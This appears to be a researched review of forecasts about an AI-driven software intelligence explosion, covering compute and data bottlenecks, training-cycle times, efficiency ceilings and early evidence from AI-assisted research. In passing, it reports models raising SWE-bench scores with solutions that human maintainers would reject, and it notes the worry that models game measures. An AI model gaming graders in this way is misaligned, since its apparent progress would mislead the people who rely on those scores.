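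The gain disappears if only near-frontier experiments are informative. A more efficient training method improves the lab's largest model and its experiments by the same proportion, so the lab can run no more experiments near the new frontier than it could near the old one. It could stop making its largest models more capable for a while and use the gains to run more experiments. Its automated researchers would then need less compute to run, but they would not get better at research.

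### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

A lab that spends 90% of its R&D compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs could use the experiment compute to repeat those final runs only nine times. If each experiment used 1% as much compute as the final runs, the lab could do 900 experiments, and at 0.1% it could do 9,000. Labs already rely on small runs, and better researchers might learn to predict large-scale results from even smaller ones.

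But being able to extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size is a one-time gain. In Whitfill and Wu's model, it multiplies the number of useful experiments by a constant and doesn't change the conditions for lasting acceleration. To remove the compute limit, AI would have to keep learning to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. There is some reason to doubt that it could, since methods whose advantage grows with scale can look useless in a small test.

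The history of AI research is also evidence against a low ceiling. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude, and the number of researchers by three or four. If the two inputs were complements, there should have been a time when adding more of one did almost nothing. Suppose they matter equally today and ρ is −0.4. Compute per researcher was 10,000 times lower in 2012, so the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers then would have sped up progress by less than 2%. This is hard to believe, because small teams were finding methods that are still in use. With ρ at −0.2, the figure is about 9%, which is still low but less implausible.

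This argument is much weaker if the input that matters is near-frontier experiments, because the number a lab can run has changed far less than its compute. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and could have made up for some of the loss. The leading labs may also have kept their own number of experiments steady by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

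### How low could the ceiling be?

Davidson also questions whether manufacturing is a good guide to AI research. Studies of ρ typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also usually measure effects within about a year. Longer-run studies tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and automated researchers might reorganise a lab in days.

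The studies also measure the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times, which is above the ceiling of 5.7 that the manufacturing figure implies. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but it is plausible that better researchers would get more from the same compute by choosing better experiments or stopping hopeless ones early.

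Finally, a lab needs only one route to better AI that does not depend on large experiments, such as improving the software around its models or using those models to produce better training data. But the routes that need the least compute may also have the least room for improvement, in which case progress would speed up briefly and then stall.

Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach various levels of ability, uses a similar value, −0.155, for coding labour and experiment compute. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will rise 100,000-fold within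 a year without new hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing such judgements with data from randomised experiments like those Ho and Whitfill proposed, perhaps using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey could detect only very strong bottlenecks. By the formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.40 times as fast if ρ is −0.2, and no manager could tell the difference. With 100 times the labour, progress is 10 or 6 times as fast, respectively. A useful experiment would therefore need to change the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of about a hundred, which is feasible only with AI researchers.

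### How short can each round become?

Even a lab with plenty of chips has to wait for its experiments and training runs to finish. The Jones equation leaves out this delay because it treats every gain in efficiency as adding to research immediately. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, includes the delay. Ord uses the term *generation time* for the length of one cycle of the feedback loop, from one AI system to the improved successor that takes over the research.

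Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total and capability eventually passes every finite level. The size of each improvement hardly matters, because a loop that adds the same small amount each generation still reaches infinity if generation times shrink fast enough.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software that manages its own work, take seconds, but each improves only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of gains. Improving the methods used in the main training run takes months.

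A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but growth could still be extremely fast. If each round took 30 days and tripled efficiency, twelve rounds would raise it about 530,000-fold in a year. Ord suggests that progress might accelerate while AI shortens the loop, settle into much faster exponential growth once the loop can't get any shorter, and level off as the software approaches its limits.

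*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a related limit on how quickly a small improvement can build on itself. Let R be the boost that an improvement gives to later research divided by the rate at which research gets harder, and let τ be the time before the boost arrives. If R is above 1, the effect of the improvement grows, but at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ, however much research the lab does. With R at 1.5, the effect takes at least 154 days to double if τ is 90 days, and at least 51 days if τ is 30. The model is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured R.

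More efficient learning shortens training, but very short runs need very large gains. Cutting a run from 90 days to one day takes a 90-fold gain in efficiency to produce the same model. Training a model with ten times the effective compute in that one day takes a 900-fold gain. The shorter run also uses fewer physical operations, so the lab loses some of the benefit of methods that work best at large scale.

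Training is also only part of a generation. Suppose a lab trains for 90 days and spends another 30 on experiments beforehand and testing afterwards. Making training ten times as fast shortens the generation from 120 days to 39, but a hundredfold speedup shortens it only to 31. To go much faster, the lab would have to speed up the experiments and testing. Better learning methods can shorten individual experiments, but when each experiment's design depends on the previous result, adding researchers and chips does not remove the wait.

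*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, estimates the total delay from retraining. Its spreadsheet model assumes that software progress would otherwise accelerate. If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion last about three times as long, and more than ten months in total unless the other assumptions are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, retraining makes it last about twice as long, and more than seven months in total. A simpler theoretical analysis in the same note gives a smaller delay because it assumes that labs will already have shortened their training runs considerably by the time the explosion begins.

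## Can a better learner make do with less data?

People learn from far less data than today's language models need, so a better learner could too. It is less clear whether such a learner would master most jobs soon after AI masters AI research, because there is no usable data for many jobs.

### The gap between models and people

In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel compared the amount of language that people and leading AI models learn from in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If each word counts as one token, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much data as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much.

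These totals exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a model learns thousands of specialties, far more than any person. But the gap is also large for single skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's previous 16 years all count as training.

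One objection, raised earlier, is that evolution may have trained the brain in advance. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more probably found good settings and goals for learning, and that the brain forms its equivalent of parameters during life. If so, evolution found a better learning method, which is what automated researchers would have to look for. The genome's small size suggests that such a method can be compact, but it is weak evidence of how hard the method is to find.

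Evolution also does not explain why models need so much data after pretraining. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, but developers employ hundreds of experts for each skill to write example answers and marking guides. A model may also attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning.

Children learn from sights and sounds as well as words. Patel puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If it is 100 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens has still had 1,000 times as much data. He doubts that the sensory data matter much for general intelligence, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, and deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This argument is only partly convincing, because someone who lacks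 one sense still learns from the others, so all the senses could contribute even though none is essential.

### Would a large enough model close the gap?

Larger models learn more from each example, so a very large one might need no more data than a person. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and Patel estimates that today's leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, models would have to grow 20-fold to match the brain.

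The Chinchilla scaling law limits how much size can help, because it adds separate penalties for limited size and limited data. Suppose a lab has divided its compute between the two as well as possible. Moving a little compute from one to the other then brings no gain, which means that:

α × (penalty for limited size) = β × (penalty for limited data)

In the originally published fit, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28, so the size penalty is 0.82 times the data penalty. With unlimited parameters, the size penalty disappears. The data penalty can then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. Since that penalty varies as 1/D^0.28, the number of tokens can shrink by a factor of:

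(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to about 10. The corrected exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, give a factor of 7. The same method gives the saving for smaller increases in size:

| Parameters, compared with the best split | Reduction in data (published exponents) | Reduction in data (corrected exponents) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 20 times (about one per synapse) | 4.5 | 4.1 |
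| 100 times | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Unlimited | 8.5 | 7.0 |

Even with unlimited parameters, a model that now trains on 10 trillion tokens would still need more than a trillion to perform as well, about 6,000 times what a person hears and reads. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, so matching them would require a different way of learning.

The exact factor is uncertain. The calculation assumes unlimited model size, and Videau and colleagues showed that the formula is inaccurate for models that are far too large for their data. The calculation also holds the loss fixed, although people are much worse than language models at guessing the next word. A model might therefore reason as well as a person at a higher loss. Accepting twice the data penalty would cut the data needed about twelvefold, because returns to data diminish steeply. Size alone cannot give today's loss from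 a human amount of text, but we cannot use the formula to work out how much text human-level reasoning requires.

Inefficient learning is acceptable when a skill is in wide demand, because a model that learns it once can use it in billions of sessions. It becomes a problem for work that is rare, private or constantly changing. According to Patel, the labs plan to handle such work by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

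### Reed's argument

Reed expects this plan to fail for most work outside coding. His argument of May 2026 runs like this:

1. AI systems become good only at what they can practise.
2. For most jobs, AI companies lack the data that a system would need to practise.
3. Greater sample efficiency does not help where the data do not exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot supply what is missing.
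5. So AI will master most jobs only through use in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed infers that AI needs practice from how uneven its abilities are. Models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when they were nowhere near able to practise law and still lost at tic-tac-toe. Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning, says an engineer spends a week on each task to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed argues that if such training generalised widely, AI companies would have shown convincing evidence of it by now.

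Reed distinguishes descriptions of a task from records of someone doing it. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet holds advice and commentary. He compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that building today's coding models would take tens of billions of hours of human labour if the internet had never existed, and he thinks most other occupations are in that position now.

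Reed gives two reasons why simulation would not help. One is that an isolated system could not tell whether it was really improving. According to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept, so a model can raise its score without writing more usable code. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

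His other reason, which he calls more speculative and associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that people reveal what they want by choosing between real products at real prices. Until a product is on the market, that information does not exist anywhere, so even a perfect simulator could not recover it.

Reed also doubts that isolated researchers could design an AI that learns new jobs as it works. To tell which of two methods for learning on the job is better, they would need to test both on a varied set of real problems.

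### Do learning methods transfer better than networks?

In Forethought's September essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson accepts Reed's first point for trained networks. But he expects automated researchers to replace the learning method, and he argues that methods such as AlphaZero transfer far better than the networks they train. He also cites the Transformer, which researchers developed for language and now also use for images, audio and robot control. Similarly, people can learn string theory using a way of learning that evolved for hunting on the savanna.

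The Transformer works in many subjects, but developers still needed large datasets in each new one. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a single method could learn many subjects from few examples. Human learning is better evidence, but nobody knows how to reproduce it.

Davidson sees several routes to human-level sample efficiency. He is unsure whether new methods of training from scratch will reach it. In-context learning already needs far fewer examples than training does. He expects it to improve greatly, probably once models can store what they learn as internal representations and not only as words. Models could also turn a small amount of real data into a large amount of practice material. If these routes fail, automated researchers could search for an entirely new approach.

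He also proposes a way to check for transfer. A lab would develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test how well it learned very different ones, such as playing World of Warcraft, using specialised accounting software or working with government IT systems. The lab would revise the method until it transferred well, and also try it on a few real-world tasks.

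This largely answers Reed's doubt about methods for learning on the job. The lab needs a varied set of tests, which AI labour could help create, not a copy of the whole economy. The answer is less complete for work where results take months to appear or depend on what customers turn out to want, because few digital tasks have those features.

### How quickly could companies collect the data?

Davidson expects companies to collect real-world data once they have a better learner, so his argument does not rely on simulations to replace it. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. That would be worth several whole careers to a learner as efficient as a person, but only one person's first four months in the job to a learner that needs 1,000 times as much experience.

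This weakens Reed's second and third points, because data that nobody has recorded yet may still be quick to record. Recording works less well for a role that only one person fills, where Davidson thinks AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice. A recording also shows only what happened after the choice someone made, so footage of drone designers would not show how a design they never built would have performed in battle.

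Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which covers both sides of this dispute, reports Reed's doubts about such schemes. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained the job aloud, the first months of data would not be enough and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects many such delays to add several years. The article also cites self-driving cars, whose developers used methods similar to AlphaZero's but needed decades instead of hours, partly because safety limited how quickly each version could learn. That history is a reason to expect real-world testing to be slow, but a car that learned as fast as a teenager would have needed much less testing.

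Companies might also refuse to share their data, which often protects them from competitors. Firms that sell AI to businesses now promise never to train on their customers' data. Davidson expects companies to make deals anyway. An AI company could pay more than the customer expects to earn from keeping the data private, or it could train a version that only that customer may use. He accepts that distrust, opposition from staff or legal barriers could block some deals, and that exclusive deals would slow learning because each model would see less data. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

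### What Davidson concedes

Davidson thinks a shortage of data could delay AI taking over AI research. Labs have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgement. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, they may have to build practice tasks for most parts of the research process. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds such tasks for leading AI companies, told the publication Transformer that human expertise is the main constraint. For example, teaching models to resist one kind of attack requires specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few top specialists to hire.

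Davidson does not expect automated AI research to need ever more data of the same kind, because better learning methods reduce the data needed for a given capability and researchers can reuse a dataset across many experiments. However, he accepts that two other factors would slow progress.

When AI first matches human researchers, it will probably do so through greater speed, numbers and knowledge, while still needing far more examples than they do to learn something new. If it then invents a replacement for the Transformer, it will have no mass of human-written tutorials and code to learn from, and it could fall back below human level at research. Davidson calls this problem a "paradigm tax". A lab could address it by having AI write a large and varied set of examples, or avoid it by passing over promising techniques, but either would slow progress. The problem should disappear once AI can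 learn a new idea from as little material as a person needs.

The other difficulty is getting training data that is better than anything human experts can provide. So far, developers have improved data largely by drawing out what people already know. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. To go beyond what experts can provide, AI would have to use scarce compute to work out better demonstrations itself, or design tasks harder than any that people have completed.

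Davidson does not regard the level of human experts as a hard limit on data quality. Setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, and reinforcement learning already produces some data of better than human quality. He adds that data in many fields has been approaching the level of the best experts. If progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect of nearing that level is probably small.

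This second cost matters for estimates of r, the returns to software research. In Patel and Han's small training runs, better data saved more compute than better model recipes did. If much of the improvement in data came from a human supply that will run out, past returns overstate what automated researchers could achieve.

Davidson would be surprised if these delays made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. He argues that they lengthen every step by roughly the same proportion, so steps that would have become shorter still do. In the earlier example, where r was 2 and the first doubling of efficiency took six months, all the doublings together took 32 months. If each took 50% longer, the total would be 48 months, and progress would still accelerate.

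That conclusion holds only if the added proportion stays roughly constant. In the same example, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before. If the time needed to produce good enough data rose by 25% with every doubling, and the rest of the work slowed down with it, each doubling would take 1.01 times as long as the one before and the acceleration would stop. Nobody has measured how the cost of producing data changes as AI moves beyond human experts, so Davidson's claim is plausible but untested.

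### Narrow and broad capabilities

Reed and Davidson could both be right, but about different abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which help it produce economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop. AI could therefore keep getting better at making training efficient while its ability to manage a factory or negotiate a contract improved much more slowly.

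In their model, broad capability grows at the rate of efficiency growth multiplied by a *pass-through*, the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% gain in efficiency. Suppose after a tenfold rise, efficiency is growing 1.6 times as fast as before, but the pass-through has halved because data on most jobs is scarce. Broad capability then grows only 0.8 times as fast as before (1.6 × 0.5), even though research on algorithms is accelerating.

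Davidson's case is strongest for narrow capabilities, because a lab can watch its AI do real research, see what goes wrong and create training data to fix it. Reed's argument is strongest for work outside the lab, and he makes an exception for coding, where AI companies learn from their own use of their models. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities the more likely of the two in the near term, and expect it mainly in software, games, mathematics and other fields where AI can check its own results.

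The main dispute is over whether narrow progress would produce a learning method that also works in other areas. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might become very good at improving benchmark scores but remain worse at the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings. However, they say a narrow system trying to raise its scores might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that keeps updating its own parameters while in use, and progress could then quickly become broad.

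Reed concludes that policymakers may be wrong to focus on what AI does inside the labs, but that doesn't follow if narrow progress is fast. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could lead to large differences in power.

### The debate since September

In October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took a position close to the narrow case in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at engineering the large GPU clusters that train AI. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

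Patel ended his June essay by asking whether AI that learns less efficiently than people could still solve the remaining research problems. In November, he argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that it probably can. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, whereas earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

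AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In two years, AI went from barely solving school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem, though it showed little sign that it could ask profound new questions. Patel thinks these abilities suit AI research even better, because labs mainly want methods that work and rarely need new theory. He also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who says people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. If so, a patient search through combinations of known ideas might turn up other important methods, though the right combination is much easier to recognise in hindsight.

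Cindy Wu objected that most of the work in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that labs can measure learning itself. They could test how quickly a system masters a video game it has never played, or whether one trained only on material from before 1700 can work out general relativity. These are better targets than an ordinary benchmark because a lab can keep making new games that no system has practised. Neither test requires access to a market, which also answers part of Reed's argument.

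Patel also argues that automated researchers could keep improving data. He says that in the first stage of training, most improvements have come from better filtering and synthetic text, work done by machine-learning researchers rather than experts in other fields. His argument is harder to make for the later stages, which his June essay described as relying on hundreds of experts for every skill.

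Patel and Lambert agree that AI will take over much of the engineering, but they differ on whether cheap, persistent experimentation can also find a new way of learning. AI's progress in mathematics is only indirect evidence on this, because a computer can check a finished proof quickly, while a lab may have to train a large model to test whether a new method learns from less data.

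## How far and how fast could efficiency rise on fixed hardware?

Forecasts of how much AI could improve its own software on a fixed stock of chips range from less than a tenfold gain in efficiency to more than a billionfold. Knowing that r starts above 1 is not enough to predict the gain, because r cannot stay there. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best, and returns to research must fall to zero as software approaches it. The size of the gain depends on how far away that limit is, how soon returns fall, and how fast progress is when AI takes over the research.

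### The comparison with human learning

Most estimates of how far efficiency could rise start from human learning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's estimate that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. Spread over thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that is about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

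| | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of a human lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Today's largest training runs | about 10²⁷ | 1,000 |
| First AI that can automate AI research, in Davidson and Houlden's simulation | 10²⁸ | 10,000 |
| GPT-6, in an early-2025 projection | 10²⁹ | 100,000 |

The last column measures room for improvement only if the AI system can do what a person can. GPT-4 could not do a researcher's job, so its figure of 21 understates how much less efficient its training was than human learning. The room for improvement also depends on how much training compute AI needs to match human researchers. If 10²⁷ operations are enough, the gap is a factor of 1,000, a tenth of what Davidson and Houlden assume.

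Nobody can count the brain's operations directly. If the true number is a hundred times lower than the table's estimate, the brain learns that much more efficiently and AI has a hundred times more room to improve. If it is a hundred times higher, most of the gap between AI and the brain disappears. Davidson and Houlden therefore allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold gap.

The figure of 10²⁴ also leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to find the brain's way of learning. Leaving it out is reasonable when measuring how efficient a finished method can be, since a model's training compute also excludes the experiments behind its design. But the figure does not show that researchers with a fixed stock of chips could find an equally good method.

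### Learners better than people

Human learning is probably not the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list seven reasons why a learner could be more efficient than a person, and guess how much each might be worth:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| The brain has far more connections than a lifetime's experience can train well | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Little of what a person experiences is relevant to their job | 3 to 10 |
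| Teaching material could be much better | 3 to 300 |
| Biology limits how brains send signals and adjust connections | 3 to 100 |
| Some people learn much better than others, and AI could combine their advantages | 3 to 10 |
| Evolution searches blindly and often misses the best design | 3 to 30 |
| Copies of an AI could exchange internal states instead of words | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low values gives about 7,000, or roughly four tenfold improvements. The high values give nearly 10¹⁴, or 14 tenfold improvements. Davidson and Houlden reduce the 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap.

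The first and largest item comes from applying the Chinchilla scaling law to the brain, treating its 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and assuming it receives one data point per second for 30 years. Such a network is far too large for its data. The corrected version of the law implies that a network of about 330 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with 44,000 times less compute. But that network would be smaller than GPT-2, and nobody thinks it could do a person's job. The brain does not follow the scaling law for language models, and it is only a guess that the way it learns has a similar trade-off between size and data.

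Davidson and Houlden add the two parts together and put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate AI research. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a central figure of 12, because it starts from the larger projection for GPT-6. These figures describe how much more a lab could get from the same large training run, and do not mean that it could train today's models with a trillionth of the compute.

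Even the low end of the range is far beyond any recorded gain. The best-documented gain in training efficiency is a 700-fold reduction in the time needed to match GPT-2, which is less than three tenfold improvements.

### How the simulation works

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's compute then stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality. Four inputs determine what happens next:

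- **The initial speed-up** is how much faster software progress becomes when the AI researchers start work. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Surveys of AI researchers suggested 10 to 28 times. A simple economic formula gives 15, because 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3) and thinking 30 times as fast adds a factor of 5.5 (30^0.5). Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because earlier AI systems will probably have found the easiest improvements already.
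- **The returns to research**, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the ceiling** is 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, with a median of 11. A year of recent progress means a tenfold rise in effective compute.
- **The loss from parallel work** is represented by an exponent, p, between 0.15 and 0.6. At the median of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.23 times as fast.

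The simulation measures software by its value to research, so one doubling is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months by this measure. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each step then does three things:

1. It doubles the level of software and adds the time this took to the total.
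2. It multiplies the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
3. It lowers r by a constant amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and growth in compute for the other half. A year of overall progress is therefore worth two years of software progress, or eight doublings, and a ceiling 11 years away is 88 doublings away. With every input at its median, the steps give:

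| Doublings completed | r | Length of next doubling | Time elapsed | Years of recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 11 days | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 9 days | 4.7 months | 1.9 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 10 days | 7.3 months | 3.0 |
| 35 | 0.72 | 17 days | 11.7 months | 4.4 |
| 47 | 0.56 | 67 days | 24 months | 5.9 |

If r stayed at 1.2 in this example, software would become infinitely good after 11 months. Because r falls, acceleration ends in less than five months, and the pace never rises much more than a third above its starting level. Most of the gain comes from the initial eightfold jump.

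### What drives the results

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold rise in effective compute. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get from ChatGPT to o3. The authors say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously, so they round the main results to 60% and 20%.

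Changing one input at a time, with the others at their medians, shows which of them matter most:

| Input | Years of progress in the first year, at the low value | At the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2 or 32) | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Starting r (0.4 or 3.6) | 1.0 | 11 |
| Years to the ceiling (6 or 16) | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Parallel-work exponent (0.15 or 0.6) | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The three-year result depends mainly on the initial speed-up and r, and less on the distance to the ceiling, which is the most speculative of the four inputs. That distance matters a great deal for the ten-year result, because software cannot advance ten years if the ceiling is only eight years away. Even if the ceiling is farther away, software rarely advances ten years in one year unless r starts high.

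Returns might not fall as steadily as the simulation assumes. Davidson and Houlden accept that returns could collapse long before software reaches the ceiling, for example if further gains needed enormous experiments, or could hold up until software has almost reached it.

They also tried accounting for the need to shorten training runs as progress speeds up. This barely changed the results, partly because the initial speed-up already includes ordinary training delays. In a second variation, AI took over research gradually, starting from today's systems. This raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%, probably because it started with a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

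### Why other forecasts differ

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect a much smaller effect in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They write that runaway software progress would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But if experiment compute limits AI research as much as capital limits American manufacturing (an elasticity of 0.7), they expect the process to fizzle out before efficiency rises tenfold.

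Erdil and Barnett also note that, of the software fields they consider, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, at three to four times a year each. They add that scientists have already automated much of their work, from programming to laboratory equipment, without any explosion in research. Neither point shows how strong the bottleneck is. Erdil and Barnett describe their evidence as low in quality and cannot rule out an elasticity of 1 or more, but they think comparison with other industries makes a software-only explosion unlikely.

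The two forecasts differ less than they appear to about when acceleration ends. In the median run above, it ends once effective compute has risen about 70-fold, compared with Erdil and Barnett's limit of less than tenfold. They disagree more about the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, which sets no ceiling on the speed-up. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights on labour and compute, 900 times as much research labour (30 times as many researchers, each 30 times as fast) makes software progress only about 4.5 times as fast, close to the ceiling of about 5. Software accounts for half of recent progress, so a lab could then make at most two and a half years of progress in one year, short of the three-year mark.

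*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted a faster takeoff. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to far surpassing the best people at every cognitive task in about a year. Davidson and Houlden roughly convert this to ten years of progress in 13 months, and their own simulation gives about a 20% chance of even faster progress.

For each step in AI ability, *AI 2027* estimated how long human researchers would take on their own, then adjusted for AI's help. It expected an AI that could automate coding to speed up progress 5-fold, and one that surpassed the best human researchers to speed it up 417-fold. Davidson and Houlden's highest initial speed-up is 32-fold. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which one of the scenario's co-authors published on Astral Codex Ten, explains that the team did not expect compute to hold AI back because smarter researchers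 can use the same compute more efficiently, and algorithmic progress already accounts for about half of AI's advance since 2020.

### What forecasters have changed

The AI Futures Project has moved towards a slower takeoff since it published *AI 2027*. Its original model implied that each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the replacement model, published at the end of December 2025, the result depends mainly on *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the median case, improvements in taste alone make each doubling take 20% longer than the last. The doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations.

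In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began accounting for the time needed to train new models, which made its forecast takeoff somewhat slower. New evidence also led Eli Lifland, one of the authors, to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which makes the forecast takeoff faster. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), recorded before these changes, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, with a 20% chance of more than about ten years. These newer forecasts include growth in the supply of chips, so a forecast for fixed hardware would show a slower takeoff.

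The group has also changed its view of when takeoff will begin, which is a separate question. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Davidson's September 2026 essay on data allows for delays that the 2025 simulation left out. He expects these delays to double, at most, the time everything takes. In the median run, that doubling would cut the first year's progress from 4.4 years' worth to 2.4, below the three-year mark.

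Efficiency could also rise a long way without an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training efficiency to rise about a thousandfold over a decade if AI does not speed up its own improvement, and a billionfold if it does. METR (2026) uses a simpler model with deliberately conservative assumptions, and in most of its simulations efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold by 2035. Both forecasts assume that labs keep adding chips for years, so researchers have more compute for experiments than they would on fixed hardware.

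## What does AI-assisted research show so far?

Anthropic, the company with the best public evidence, now seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. That does not yet show a self-sustaining feedback loop. AI can do more of the work without speeding up progress if the remaining work limits the pace. Progress can also speed up because a company hires more people and buys more chips. The loop sustains itself only if each system's gains in research ability outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

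### How much of the work AI does

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line were as good and concise as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output under standard economic models. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree.

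Staff report larger gains. In the spring, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do all their work four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

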